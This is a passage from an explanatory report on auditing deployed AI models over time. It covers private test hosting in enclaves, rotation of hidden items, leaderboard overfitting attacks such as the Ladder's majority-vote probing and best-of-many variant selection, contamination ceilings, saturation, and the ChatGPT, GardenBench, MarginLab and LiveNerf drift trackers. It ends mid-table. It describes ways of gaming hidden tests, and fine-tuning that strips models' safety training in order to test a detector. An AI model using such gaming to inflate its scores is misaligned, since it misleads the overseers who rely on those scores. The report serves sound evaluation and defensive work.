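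### The trust and cost that remain

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and had the most to gain from seeing the prompts. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system for comparison because each build includes private signing keys. The team also found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, but Google would have had to deliberately abuse its position to read the prompts, which is a much smaller risk than the one posed by an ordinary server log.

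Enclave software can also have security holes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of a different system, which Meta uses to process WhatsApp users' messages inside enclaves. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used those files to add code without changing the fingerprint.

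The extra computing cost is small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, a figure from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil sells this kind of secure hosting, report 6.7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, and 11.1% in another test. The overhead rose to 33–38% when researchers also recorded the model's internal activity, because the recording tool sends far more traffic over the encrypted link between the main processor and the graphics chip. An audit limited to asking questions would avoid this higher figure. Even at 11%, the $24 weekly audit budgeted earlier would cost less than $3 more.

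Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are the main expense. An auditor might accept that work once for a major safety test, but probably not every week. Larger models would also need enclaves that span many machines, which the team has not built yet.

A more basic limitation for repeated audits is that the enclave tests the copy of the model that the owner uploads, which may not behave like the service customers use. A test in a separate enclave would have missed Anthropic's routing error. The enclave could confirm that the weights still perform as they did, but the auditor would need to send ordinary requests to the public endpoint to find faults in how the provider serves them. Providers could close this gap by serving customers from enclaves too, so that anyone could check the fingerprint of the software in use.

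### Promises and rotation

The usual alternative is a no-retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to store the auditor's prompts or train on them. It costs little and works with the endpoint that customers use. Isaac and colleagues say that such agreements have long kept outside prompts confidential. But the promise is hard to check, and an engineer might log the prompts by mistake.

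Auditors can limit the damage from a leak by holding back most of their questions. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, 12,000 are public for practice and 12,000 are private for the official test. A smaller auditor could divide a private pool into blocks and retire each block after a few uses.

Suppose an auditor has a pool of 1,000 items, sends 100 to one provider each week, and allows each item to appear in no more than five audits. The exposure budget is 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 item-uses. At 100 a week, it lasts 50 weeks. The auditor can spend it in different ways:

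| Plan | Items the provider has received after 10 weeks | After 50 weeks | Most audits any item appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 items every week | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A different 100 each week, cycling through the pool | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| One block of 100 for five weeks, then the next block | 200 | 1,000 | 5 |

Cycling through the pool sends the provider every question by week 10. Although no item appears often, one stored copy is enough for a leak. Using one block at a time keeps 800 items unseen at week 10 and allows the more precise comparison between identical items within each five-week period.

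To equate each block with the next, the auditor can run the old and new blocks together at every changeover. Doing so uses one of the new block's five audits, so the pool lasts 41 weeks instead of 50.

The benefit of rotation depends on how leaks happen. If each item had an independent 1% chance of leaking every time the auditor sent it, about 41% of a fixed suite would have leaked after 52 weekly audits. If items were retired after five uses, each would have only a 4% chance of leaking before its last use. But leaks are unlikely to be independent. A provider that stores all requests exposes the whole block on the first day, and rotation then helps only because the next block is still unseen.

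An auditor testing several providers could also give each one different items. With four providers, each would get 250 items, enough for 12 monthly audits at the same limits. If one provider's model later reproduced an item that only another provider had received, the auditor would have a clue about where the leak began. But the providers' scores would no longer be directly comparable.

The auditor can check for leaks by comparing the model's scores on used items with its scores on a block that has never left the auditor's computers. If the model does much better on the used items, they may have leaked. With 100 items of each kind, though, the auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

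### Overfitting a test through its scores

A developer can overfit a test without seeing the questions, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and the developer can combine information from many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit answers for a test set whose correct labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on part of it.

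Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sets of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then answers each item by majority vote among these sets, which combines their small advantages over chance.

By a standard approximation, an attacker could score about 66% on a 200-item test with 100 random submissions, and about 81% with 500. On a 4,000-item test, 500 submissions would yield only about 58%, so small suites are much easier to attack. The attacker would still score about 50% on any new set of items.

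The Ladder is a rule for reporting scores that makes the attack much less effective. The organizer sets a margin and reports a new score only if it beats the previous reported score by more than the margin. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old score. The organizer also rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Here is an invented series with a margin of two points:

| Submission | Measured score | Reported score |
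|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 82% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 82% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 82% |

The competitor learns only that submission 2 was not clearly better, so small lucky gains no longer help the attack. With ordinary reporting, the error an attacker can cause grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt proved an upper limit on this error that grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error under ordinary reporting by roughly ten, but the Ladder's limit by only 1.26.

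The right margin is hard to guess in advance, so they also designed a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new and old answers item by item and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. They tested it with 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and another 8,000 that the attack could not affect. Kaggle's method gave the attacker a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would explain. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking barely changed. That competition had already shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the rule does little harm to honest competitors.

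Competitors can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts and with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes eight times as many items.

The Ladder never reports a decline, so it is unsuitable as the main output of a repeated audit. In the table, the fifth submission was 6.6 points worse than the third, yet the reported score stayed at 82%. An auditor could instead record every score privately and tell the provider only whether the result had changed by more than a set amount. The provider would then have less information to tune against, and the auditor could still warn users about a decline.

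A simpler way for developers of language models to benefit from hidden tests is to submit many versions and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which Trask and colleagues cite, found that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before publishing the top scorer. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it invited all developers to submit more models, and that it was not unfair to the others if one developer chose to test more often.

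Publishing only the best of several results would bias the score upward even with equal access. With 27 equally good variants and independent errors, the best score on the hypothetical 100-item suite would be about 4.5 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. The organizer can test the winner again on new items to find out how much, and publish only that second score.

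### CapBencher: a ceiling that honest models should not pass

Private benchmarks also require everyone to trust the organization that holds them, as *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark* points out. *CapBencher*, a later version of that work, proposes publishing the questions in a form that hides the full answers and makes cheating detectable.

The benchmark's creator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers, then picks one at random as the key. An invented example is "Name a prime number between 10 and 14." Both 11 and 13 are correct, but the published key contains only one of them, say 13. Even a perfect model should average only 50% over many such questions, so a model that scores well above 50% has probably learned the key.

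The model does not have to choose its answers at random. Even if it always picks 11, that habit cannot help it, because the creator chose each key at random.

Suppose a model matches the key on 60% of 200 items with a 50% ceiling. That is 120 matches, when a perfect honest model would average 100. The standard deviation of the number of matches is

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07

so the result is 20/7.07, or 2.8, standard deviations above the average. The exact chance of 120 or more matches is about 0.3%, or one in 350. It is lower still for an honest model that gets some of the questions wrong. This is strong evidence against a single model, but if an auditor tested 100 perfect, honest models, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one reached 120.

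Contamination can also stay below the ceiling. If a model has memorized a share m of the keys and would answer a share a of the other questions correctly, then

expected score = m + (1 − m) × a × 0.5

A perfect model would need to have memorized a fifth of the keys to average 60%. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly would need to have memorized a third, and it could memorize up to a sixth without averaging above the 50% ceiling. A score below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated. The method also can't detect training on the questions alone, because learning to give correct answers doesn't reveal which one the creator chose.

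*CapBencher* reports that the method accurately detected overfitting across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods. The method also preserves the ranking of models, which matters for a leaderboard. But in a repeated audit, the ceiling makes declines harder to see. If a model's true accuracy fell by ten points, its expected score would fall by only five. The auditor can avoid this by keeping a private list of all the correct answers and marking each response twice, once against the full list to measure ability and once against the key to check for leakage.

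Repeating the items does not strengthen the leakage test. If the keys happen to match an honest model's usual answers on 110 of 200 items, the model will score about 55% every week. Ten such scores are no stronger evidence of leakage than one, so an auditor who wants stronger evidence needs new items with new random keys.

### Secrecy and saturation

Keeping questions hidden does not stop a benchmark from becoming too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that scores no longer clearly separated the leading models. They compared the top model with the fifth-best using

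R = (top score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the random error, and they counted 0.7 or above as high.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and several, including the ARC-AGI reasoning test, still separated models after long use. Experts may write harder questions that leave models more room to improve. But the researchers warn that this comparison is uncertain because crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average.

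The evidence on secrecy is even more limited, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With so few, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The most consistent predictors of saturation were age and size, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. Size is partly built into the index, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself to keep huge benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 1,000 items, their index is 0.94, or very high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.13, or low saturation. When they tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks was fairly stable but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the count of 29 is much less certain than the ranking.

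Saturation and contamination are separate. Models can saturate a completely secret test by mastering the task, and Akhtar and colleagues say that saturation is then a sign of progress. A very hard test can also be contaminated but far from saturated, if models have memorized a fifth of it and still fail most of it. So a finding that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones would not mean that secrecy had failed to prevent leaks.

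### Checking questions that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks, run the code and argue about the tests. With a hidden suite, only the auditor and a few trusted reviewers can do that. In the double-blind pilot, Google could not examine the prompts for ambiguity or check AVERI's judgement of the responses. If a provider disputes a bad result on a secret test, the public cannot tell who is right.

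ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government, advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand a result and use it responsibly. An auditor can publish the marking rules, the number of items, the error rate found in review and some examples without revealing live questions. Outsiders can learn from practice sets like AILuminate's what kind of question to expect, but they can't use them to find a wrong answer key in the private set. An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can look for such mistakes, but adds one more person who might leak the items.

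Under the block plan, the auditor could publish each set of 100 items after rotating it out, along with the model's saved responses, so that everyone could eventually check them. Outsiders would find any mistakes weeks late, but the auditor could then re-mark the responses and correct the earlier scores. The auditor would also have to replace the published items, which would cost $3,000 per block at the $30 per question assumed earlier.

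## The 2023 ChatGPT study, GardenBench and MarginLab: reading changes in small test scores

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. In July 2023, many people took the study as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. OpenAI kept both versions of each model available through its API, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. In one test, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

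### A changed habit that looked like lost ability

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by answering "yes" every time. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. In most cases, none of the models did the arithmetic. Asked about 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and then said, without testing them, that none divided it.

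A balanced test would have reduced this problem. Let h be the share of primes that a model calls prime, and c the share of non-primes that it calls not prime. If half the numbers are prime, then

score = (h + c)/2

A model that always answers "prime" has h = 1 and c = 0, and one that always answers "not prime" has h = 0 and c = 1, so both have a balanced score of 50%. An auditor should also report h and c separately, because a model could switch from one habit to the other without changing its balanced score, and its users would notice.

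Chen and colleagues added 500 non-primes in a revised version of the study. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points, from 84.0% to 51.1%, instead of by 95. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must also have rejected about 70% of the non-primes, so it was not answering "prime" every time. Differences between the two sets of non-primes may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, so a model could not reject any of their non-primes just by looking at the last digit.

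The June version of GPT-4 had apparently stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, so the remaining drop does not show that it had lost the ability to do the task. In the original test, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. A second test in the revised study supports this explanation. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a range, meaning those for which repeatedly adding up the squares of the digits eventually gives 1. Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%, when it did not. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning.

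In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized the study as showing no loss of capability but a change in how the models responded to certain prompts. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The distinction between lost capability and changed behavior may not matter much, however, to a customer whose prompts have stopped working.

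### Working code marked as a failure

The study's code test had a different fault. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Chat programs use these marks to display code, but the judge could not run replies that contained them. When the researchers removed everything except the code, GPT-4's June score was higher than its March score.

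| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 non-primes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 50 coding problems, replies as written | 52% | 10% |
| 50 coding problems, code only | 52% | 70% |

The rise from 52% to 70% amounts to only nine problems, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming. But the 70% score shows that GPT-4 could still solve far more than a tenth of them.

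The failures were still real in the sense that the prompt had asked for code only, and the change would have broken any program that ran GPT-4's replies directly. An auditor can score each reply twice, once as written and once after removing the formatting. If only the first score falls, the model has probably changed how it presents its answers.

Strict marking can also create an apparent improvement. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, built with the software framework LangChain. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but LangChain could not read it because it was in the wrong format. In another test, which required a yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized the first letter.

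The revised study also measured how much an unchanged model's answers vary, which many later trackers do not. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 survey questions to GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its opinions differed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Random variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

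Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that mostly cancel out in the total. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% could have gone from right to wrong while 4.0% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes were probably random.

### GardenBench's daily scores

GardenBench, launched in 2026, is a small set of private questions that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues put to 16 models from seven companies. It has 11 suites covering everyday tasks such as naming a bird from a photograph, reading a transit map, decoding a word and finding a fact in a long text. The paper reports 105 items in one place and 102 in another, and the items in its list of suites add up to 107. A program compares each reply with the expected text and gives no partial credit. Models cannot use tools,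 and a reply that takes longer than five minutes counts as wrong.

The test runs daily on most models, but less often on the most expensive ones to save money. From August 17 to 31, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score at 73%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 72%. Every model's score varied from day to day, and the top two sometimes changed places. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found no consistent trend for any model, but suggested that the daily changes might reflect models improving and degrading after release.

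Chance could also produce those movements. GardenBench asks the same questions every day, so only the variation in the model's own answers matters. Let v be the average variance of an answer when the model repeats an item, and n the number of items in a suite. The total score is the average of the 11 suite scores, so

variance of the daily score = (sum of v/n over the 11 suites) / 11²

With v = 0.05, the value in the invented pool of questions used earlier, the standard error is 2.2 points. The real v is unknown because each model answers each item only once a day, but it cannot exceed p(1−p), where p is the model's average score on the suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol's published results, this limits the standard error to about 3.3 points if its answers are independent.

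An unchanged model could easily produce the reported pattern. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest and lowest of 15 daily scores would typically be almost eight points apart. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on August 23 and 26. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol is truly one point better, it would still score lower on roughly two days in five.

The two DeepSeek models had the largest swings, but they also took a much shorter test because they could not process images. They answered only the four text suites, which contain 35 items. With the same v, their standard error would be 4.0 points, and 15 daily scores would typically span about 14 points. The smallest suite has five items, so changing one answer there moves a text-only score by five points. DeepSeek's larger swings are therefore weak evidence that its models were less stable.

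Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also discuss a possible link between the scores and an announced change to the model. During a trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26 and did worse the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had adjusted the model since release. But the score after a record high is always lower unless it matches or beats the record, so a single day's fall is weak evidence of a change. Comparing average scores over several runs before and after the date of the adjustment would be more informative.

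Repeated runs on the same day could show whether a model is really changing. Suppose the auditor runs the suite five times within an hour, on each of ten days. Any difference between runs in the same hour is probably random, so these runs provide a direct estimate of the noise. If the standard error of one run is 2.2 points and the model never changes, the ten daily averages should have a standard deviation of about 2.2/√5, or 1.0 point. If the model's true score also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two points, the daily averages should have a standard deviation of

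√(2² + 1.0²) = 2.2 points

A standard test comparing variation between days with variation within days would detect a difference of this size more than 90% of the time. With only one run a day, an unchanged model's scores would also have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the auditor could not tell the two cases apart. The 50 runs would cost about $160 for a model of average price, since running all 16 models once costs less than $50.

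Running an open-weight reference model with fixed settings would also show how much a score varies from noise alone. Checking individual items would help too, because random variation tends to affect different items each day, while a lasting fault may make the same ones fail repeatedly.

GardenBench shares some of the 2023 study's marking problems. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that Anthropic's models often included their reasoning when told not to, and that the program then marked even correct answers wrong. Claude Fable 5 averaged 15% on the cipher suite, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 85% and both DeepSeek models averaged 99%. Formatting may explain much of that gap, though refusals or a real weakness could also contribute. Counting format errors is reasonable when testing everyday usefulness, but an auditor needs to know whether a score fell because of worse decoding or extra text.

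Two suites are also too hard to reveal much decline. No model averaged more than 12% on questions about photographed bookshelves or 18% on counting clothes in a closet. Together these suites make up 2/11 of the score, so a model that began failing every question in both would lose less than three points from its total. GardenBench always starts at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so it could also miss faults that occur only at busier hours.

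### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro each day and publishes the share solved. This can reveal faults in Claude Code itself, like those of spring 2026. According to the description quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab has no affiliation with the model developers and always uses the latest release of Claude Code and Anthropic's newest model.

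At the end of January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant decline in Claude Opus 4.5's success rate over the previous month, from a baseline of 58% to 54% across 655 runs. Whether a four-point drop is significant depends on how precisely MarginLab knew the baseline.

If the baseline was exactly 58%, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points. The fall is 2.07 standard errors. An unchanged model would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about 4% of the time, which just meets the usual 5% standard. But the baseline also came from test runs, so it has its own random error. The table shows how the result depends on the number of baseline runs.

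| Runs behind the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a difference this large with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline treated as exact | 1.9 points | 4% |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 14% |
| 350 | 3.3 points | 22% |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 58% |

The four-point fall would be significant at the 5% level only with a baseline of about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing. The decline may have been real, but it was not clearly significant on these assumptions.

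The calculation could overstate the error because it treats every run as a new, randomly chosen task. If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks, the true error is smaller. With a variance of 0.10 per repeated answer instead of about 0.25, and 655 runs behind each score, the chance would fall from 14% to about 2%. But busy servers or a bad release could affect all of a day's runs together, which would make the error larger. With results for each task and day, others could estimate both effects.

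MarginLab also appears to treat the baseline as exact in its published thresholds. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives later thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The standard formula gives 13.8 points when one day of 50 runs is compared with a known baseline of 56%, but 19.5 points when two separate days of 50 runs are compared with each other.

These thresholds are also smaller than the minimum detectable effect. If the true success rate fell by exactly 13.8 points, random error would push the measured fall below the threshold about half the time. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the true rate would have to fall by almost 20 points for a single day's test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The weekly and monthly figures are more useful but take longer to reflect a decline.

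### What the harness fault can explain

Anthropic's Claude Code team acknowledged introducing a harness fault on January 26 and rolling it back on January 28. The product therefore changed during the period in which MarginLab reported a decline, and the fault may have lowered scores on those days. It cannot explain lower scores before January 26, and it does not show that anything was wrong with the model itself.

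The fault could have affected at most three daily tests, or 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by four points without any other cause, it would have had to reduce the success rate in those 150 runs by

4 × 655/150 = 17.5 points

That would mean a success rate of about 40% for three days, which should have stood out even in the noisy daily results. A smaller effect from the fault, combined with chance, is more plausible than the fault alone.

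A decline in MarginLab's scores is hard to explain because both the model and its harness, Claude Code, can change. An auditor could run an older, fixed version of Claude Code alongside the latest one on the same tasks. If only the latest version did worse, the update would be the likely cause. If both did worse, the cause would more likely be the model or the servers. This would double the cost, and the old version might eventually stop working with the service.

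Other measurements can help narrow down the cause. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* suggests looking at the number of tool calls and the running time as well as the success rate. If Claude Code solves fewer tasks while making many more tool calls, it may be struggling. If it takes longer without using more tokens, the servers may be slow.

More runs would help most, but they are expensive. One of SWE-bench's creators suggested using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. MarginLab's 50 daily tasks would cost about $100–150 a day at API prices, which MarginLab avoids by using a $200-a-month subscription. Running 300 tasks five times a day would cost $3,000–4,500 a day at the same API prices.

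### Why daily testing raises false alarms

Daily tests produce false alarms even sooner than weekly ones. For one unchanged model and a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79, or 79%

GardenBench tests 11 of its models daily. Applying a significance test at the 5% level to each of them each day for 15 days would produce about eight false alarms, even if no model changed and the auditor knew every baseline exactly.

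The problem remains if the auditor combines results as they arrive. Suppose the auditor adds each day's answers to a running total, tests the total every day, and plans to report a change as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. After 20 tests, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%, five times the intended rate. This is lower than the 64% for 20 independent tests because the daily totals share most of their data. MarginLab checks daily, weekly and monthly results, so it has the same problem, and the 4% calculated above does not account for it.

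The simplest remedy is to make each daily test stricter by dividing the 5% among all 365. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% but raises each test's minimum detectable effect by about two-thirds. The auditor can instead use a sequential test and check it after every answer without increasing the overall false-alarm rate.

### Betting that a model has changed

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test based on an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the current model behaves differently from the baseline model. Both models answer the same prompt, and a program gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The bettor's wealth then changes as follows:

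new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here b is the score of the baseline model's answer and b′ is the score of the current model's answer. The function φ, which sets the bets, is in this test a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which differences to bet on. Each bet must be fixed before the next scores are known. The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore small changes, because dividing by exp(ε) shrinks the wealth slightly with every prompt. When ε is 0, the test is for any change at all.

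For an invented example with right and wrong answers, let φ be 0.4 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ε be 0:

| Baseline model | Current model | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.6 |
| Both right or both wrong | Both right or both wrong | 1 |

If the model has not changed, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so the wealth stays at 1 on average. If the model has gotten worse, the first outcome is more common and the wealth tends to grow. Nine losses with no gains would bring it to 1.4⁹, or about 20.7.

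The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the model has not changed, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however many times the auditor checks. An auditor following 16 models could raise the threshold for each to 16 × 20 = 320 to keep the chance of any false alarm across all of them at or below 5%.

Smaller changes take more answers to detect. Suppose a model's score falls by four points because 12% of items go from right to wrong and 8% go from wrong to right. With the best fixed bet (0.2 instead of 0.4), the wealth would take roughly 740 pairs of answers to reach 20. For a ten-point fall, with 15% lost and 5% gained, the best fixed bet would need only about 115 pairs. A real test would usually need more, because the best bet has to be estimated from the answers.

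Richter and colleagues tried the method on three small open models, using prompts that sometimes lead models to write toxic text. They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training and saved ten altered versions. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts. The results are encouraging, but deliberately removing safety training may produce a clearer change than a fault in a commercial service would.

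A sequential test can be slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. While the model stays the same, losing bets gradually reduce the wealth. In the four-point example, a bettor who kept betting 0.2 on an unchanged model would typically have only about 0.05 left after 740 pairs, and would have to recover the loss before reaching 20. The auditor can restart the test every few months, but each restart allows another 5% chance of a false alarm. The neural network can limit the losses by learning to make smaller bets when it detects no difference.

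The test also needs baseline answers, which are difficult to obtain once a provider has replaced the old model, so the auditor has to collect them in advance. The auditor also has to use each answer only once. If the baseline model got an item right by luck and the auditor compared that same answer with a new one every day, the bettor would keep winning from a single piece of luck, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold. Treating MarginLab's baseline as exact creates a similar error. Running 50 comparisons a day for 30 days would require 1,500 saved answers, which would cost $60 at four cents each, or $3,000–4,500 for coding tasks at $2–3 each.

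## LiveNerf: a 78-question panel checked against known changes

LiveNerf is an open-source project that investigates the common complaint that companies quietly weaken, or "nerf" in gaming slang, their models after launch. Its developer, Nathan Langley, who writes as NinjaHawk, began collecting a baseline for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after the model's release. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports no detectable decline. The project also ran positive controls, deliberate and known changes used to check that a test can detect a real one. In those checks, accuracy could not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from the model it replaced.

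### Choosing questions that respond to small changes

LiveNerf started with 2,336 public questions from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), mathematics competitions, and the 2025 and 2026 AIME (an American school mathematics contest). Much of this material is now too easy to rank new models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations, and Opus 5.5 answered about 93% of LiveNerf's pool correctly on the first attempt.

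The project asked Opus 5.5 each question four times. The model got about 97% of the questions either always right or always wrong, and 78 of the rest became the panel. Every day, LiveNerf runs the panel and 12 control questions with the same version of Claude Code, prompts and marking rules. MarginLab doesn't keep its version of Claude Code fixed, so a fall in LiveNerf's score is more likely to come from the model or Anthropic's servers. However, LiveNerf would miss a fault that exists only in a newer version of Claude Code.

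A small loss of ability lowers a model's score most on questions it sometimes gets wrong. In the simplest IRT model, where every item has a discrimination of 1, a small loss d lowers the chance p of a right answer by about d × p(1−p). The drop is largest when p is 50%, which is also why Ndzomga kept tasks of middling difficulty for ranking agents. Results on these questions are also noisier, but the noise grows only with the square root of p(1−p), so they are still better for detecting a loss. The table shows the effect of a loss of 0.2 on the IRT scale, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection.

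| Chance of a right answer before | Chance after | Fall | Answers needed in each audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 5.0 points | 1,600 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 3.4 points | 2,300 |
| 95% | 94.0% | 1.0 point | 7,600 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2 points | 36,000 |

Easy questions, however, are better for detecting faults that spoil answers regardless of difficulty, as Anthropic's stray Thai characters may have done. If a fault ruins 4% of answers at random, accuracy on an easy question might fall from 99% to 95%, which an auditor could detect with about 290 answers per audit. On a harder question, accuracy might fall only from 50% to 48%, which would take about 9,800 answers to detect. A suite should therefore include some easy questions and report them separately. NinjaHawk gives no separate score for LiveNerf's 12 control questions.

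The panel is cheap to run, probably a few dollars a day. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $20 per million output tokens. At that price, the 90 daily answers would cost $1.06 at LiveNerf's median length of about 590 tokens. The full cost is higher because some answers are much longer and Claude Code sends its own instructions with each question. Screening required 9,344 answers, which would cost about $110 at the same length, about as much as the output from three months of daily runs.

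### Why screening scores make a bad baseline

LiveNerf could not use the screening answers as its baseline because it had used them to choose the questions. A question that Opus 5.5 answers correctly 95% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one wrong answer in four attempts. The question would then usually score 75% in screening and could qualify for the panel, but it would average 95% on later days.

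In an invented example, a model gets 40 questions right half the time and 600 questions right 98% of the time, and its answers to the rest never vary. On average, 35 of the 50% questions and 47 of the 98% questions would give mixed results in screening. The model would score about 64% on these 82 questions during screening and average 77% on the next run, even though it had not changed. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being unusual tend to be less unusual the next time.

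The drift goes the other way if an auditor keeps the questions that a model answered well. Users may do this without meaning to. Someone who retries a month later the prompts that first impressed them most will, on average, get worse answers from an unchanged model. This could account for some of the complaints that led to LiveNerf.

The project's baseline uses new answers, collected over ten days. Luck in the screening round doesn't affect these answers, so an unchanged model should have the same average score in the baseline and in every later window. Screening on four answers still makes the panel somewhat less sensitive, because some of its questions are less uncertain than they first appeared.

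### Three ten-day windows

| Window | Accuracy | Change from baseline, with standard error | Median output tokens |
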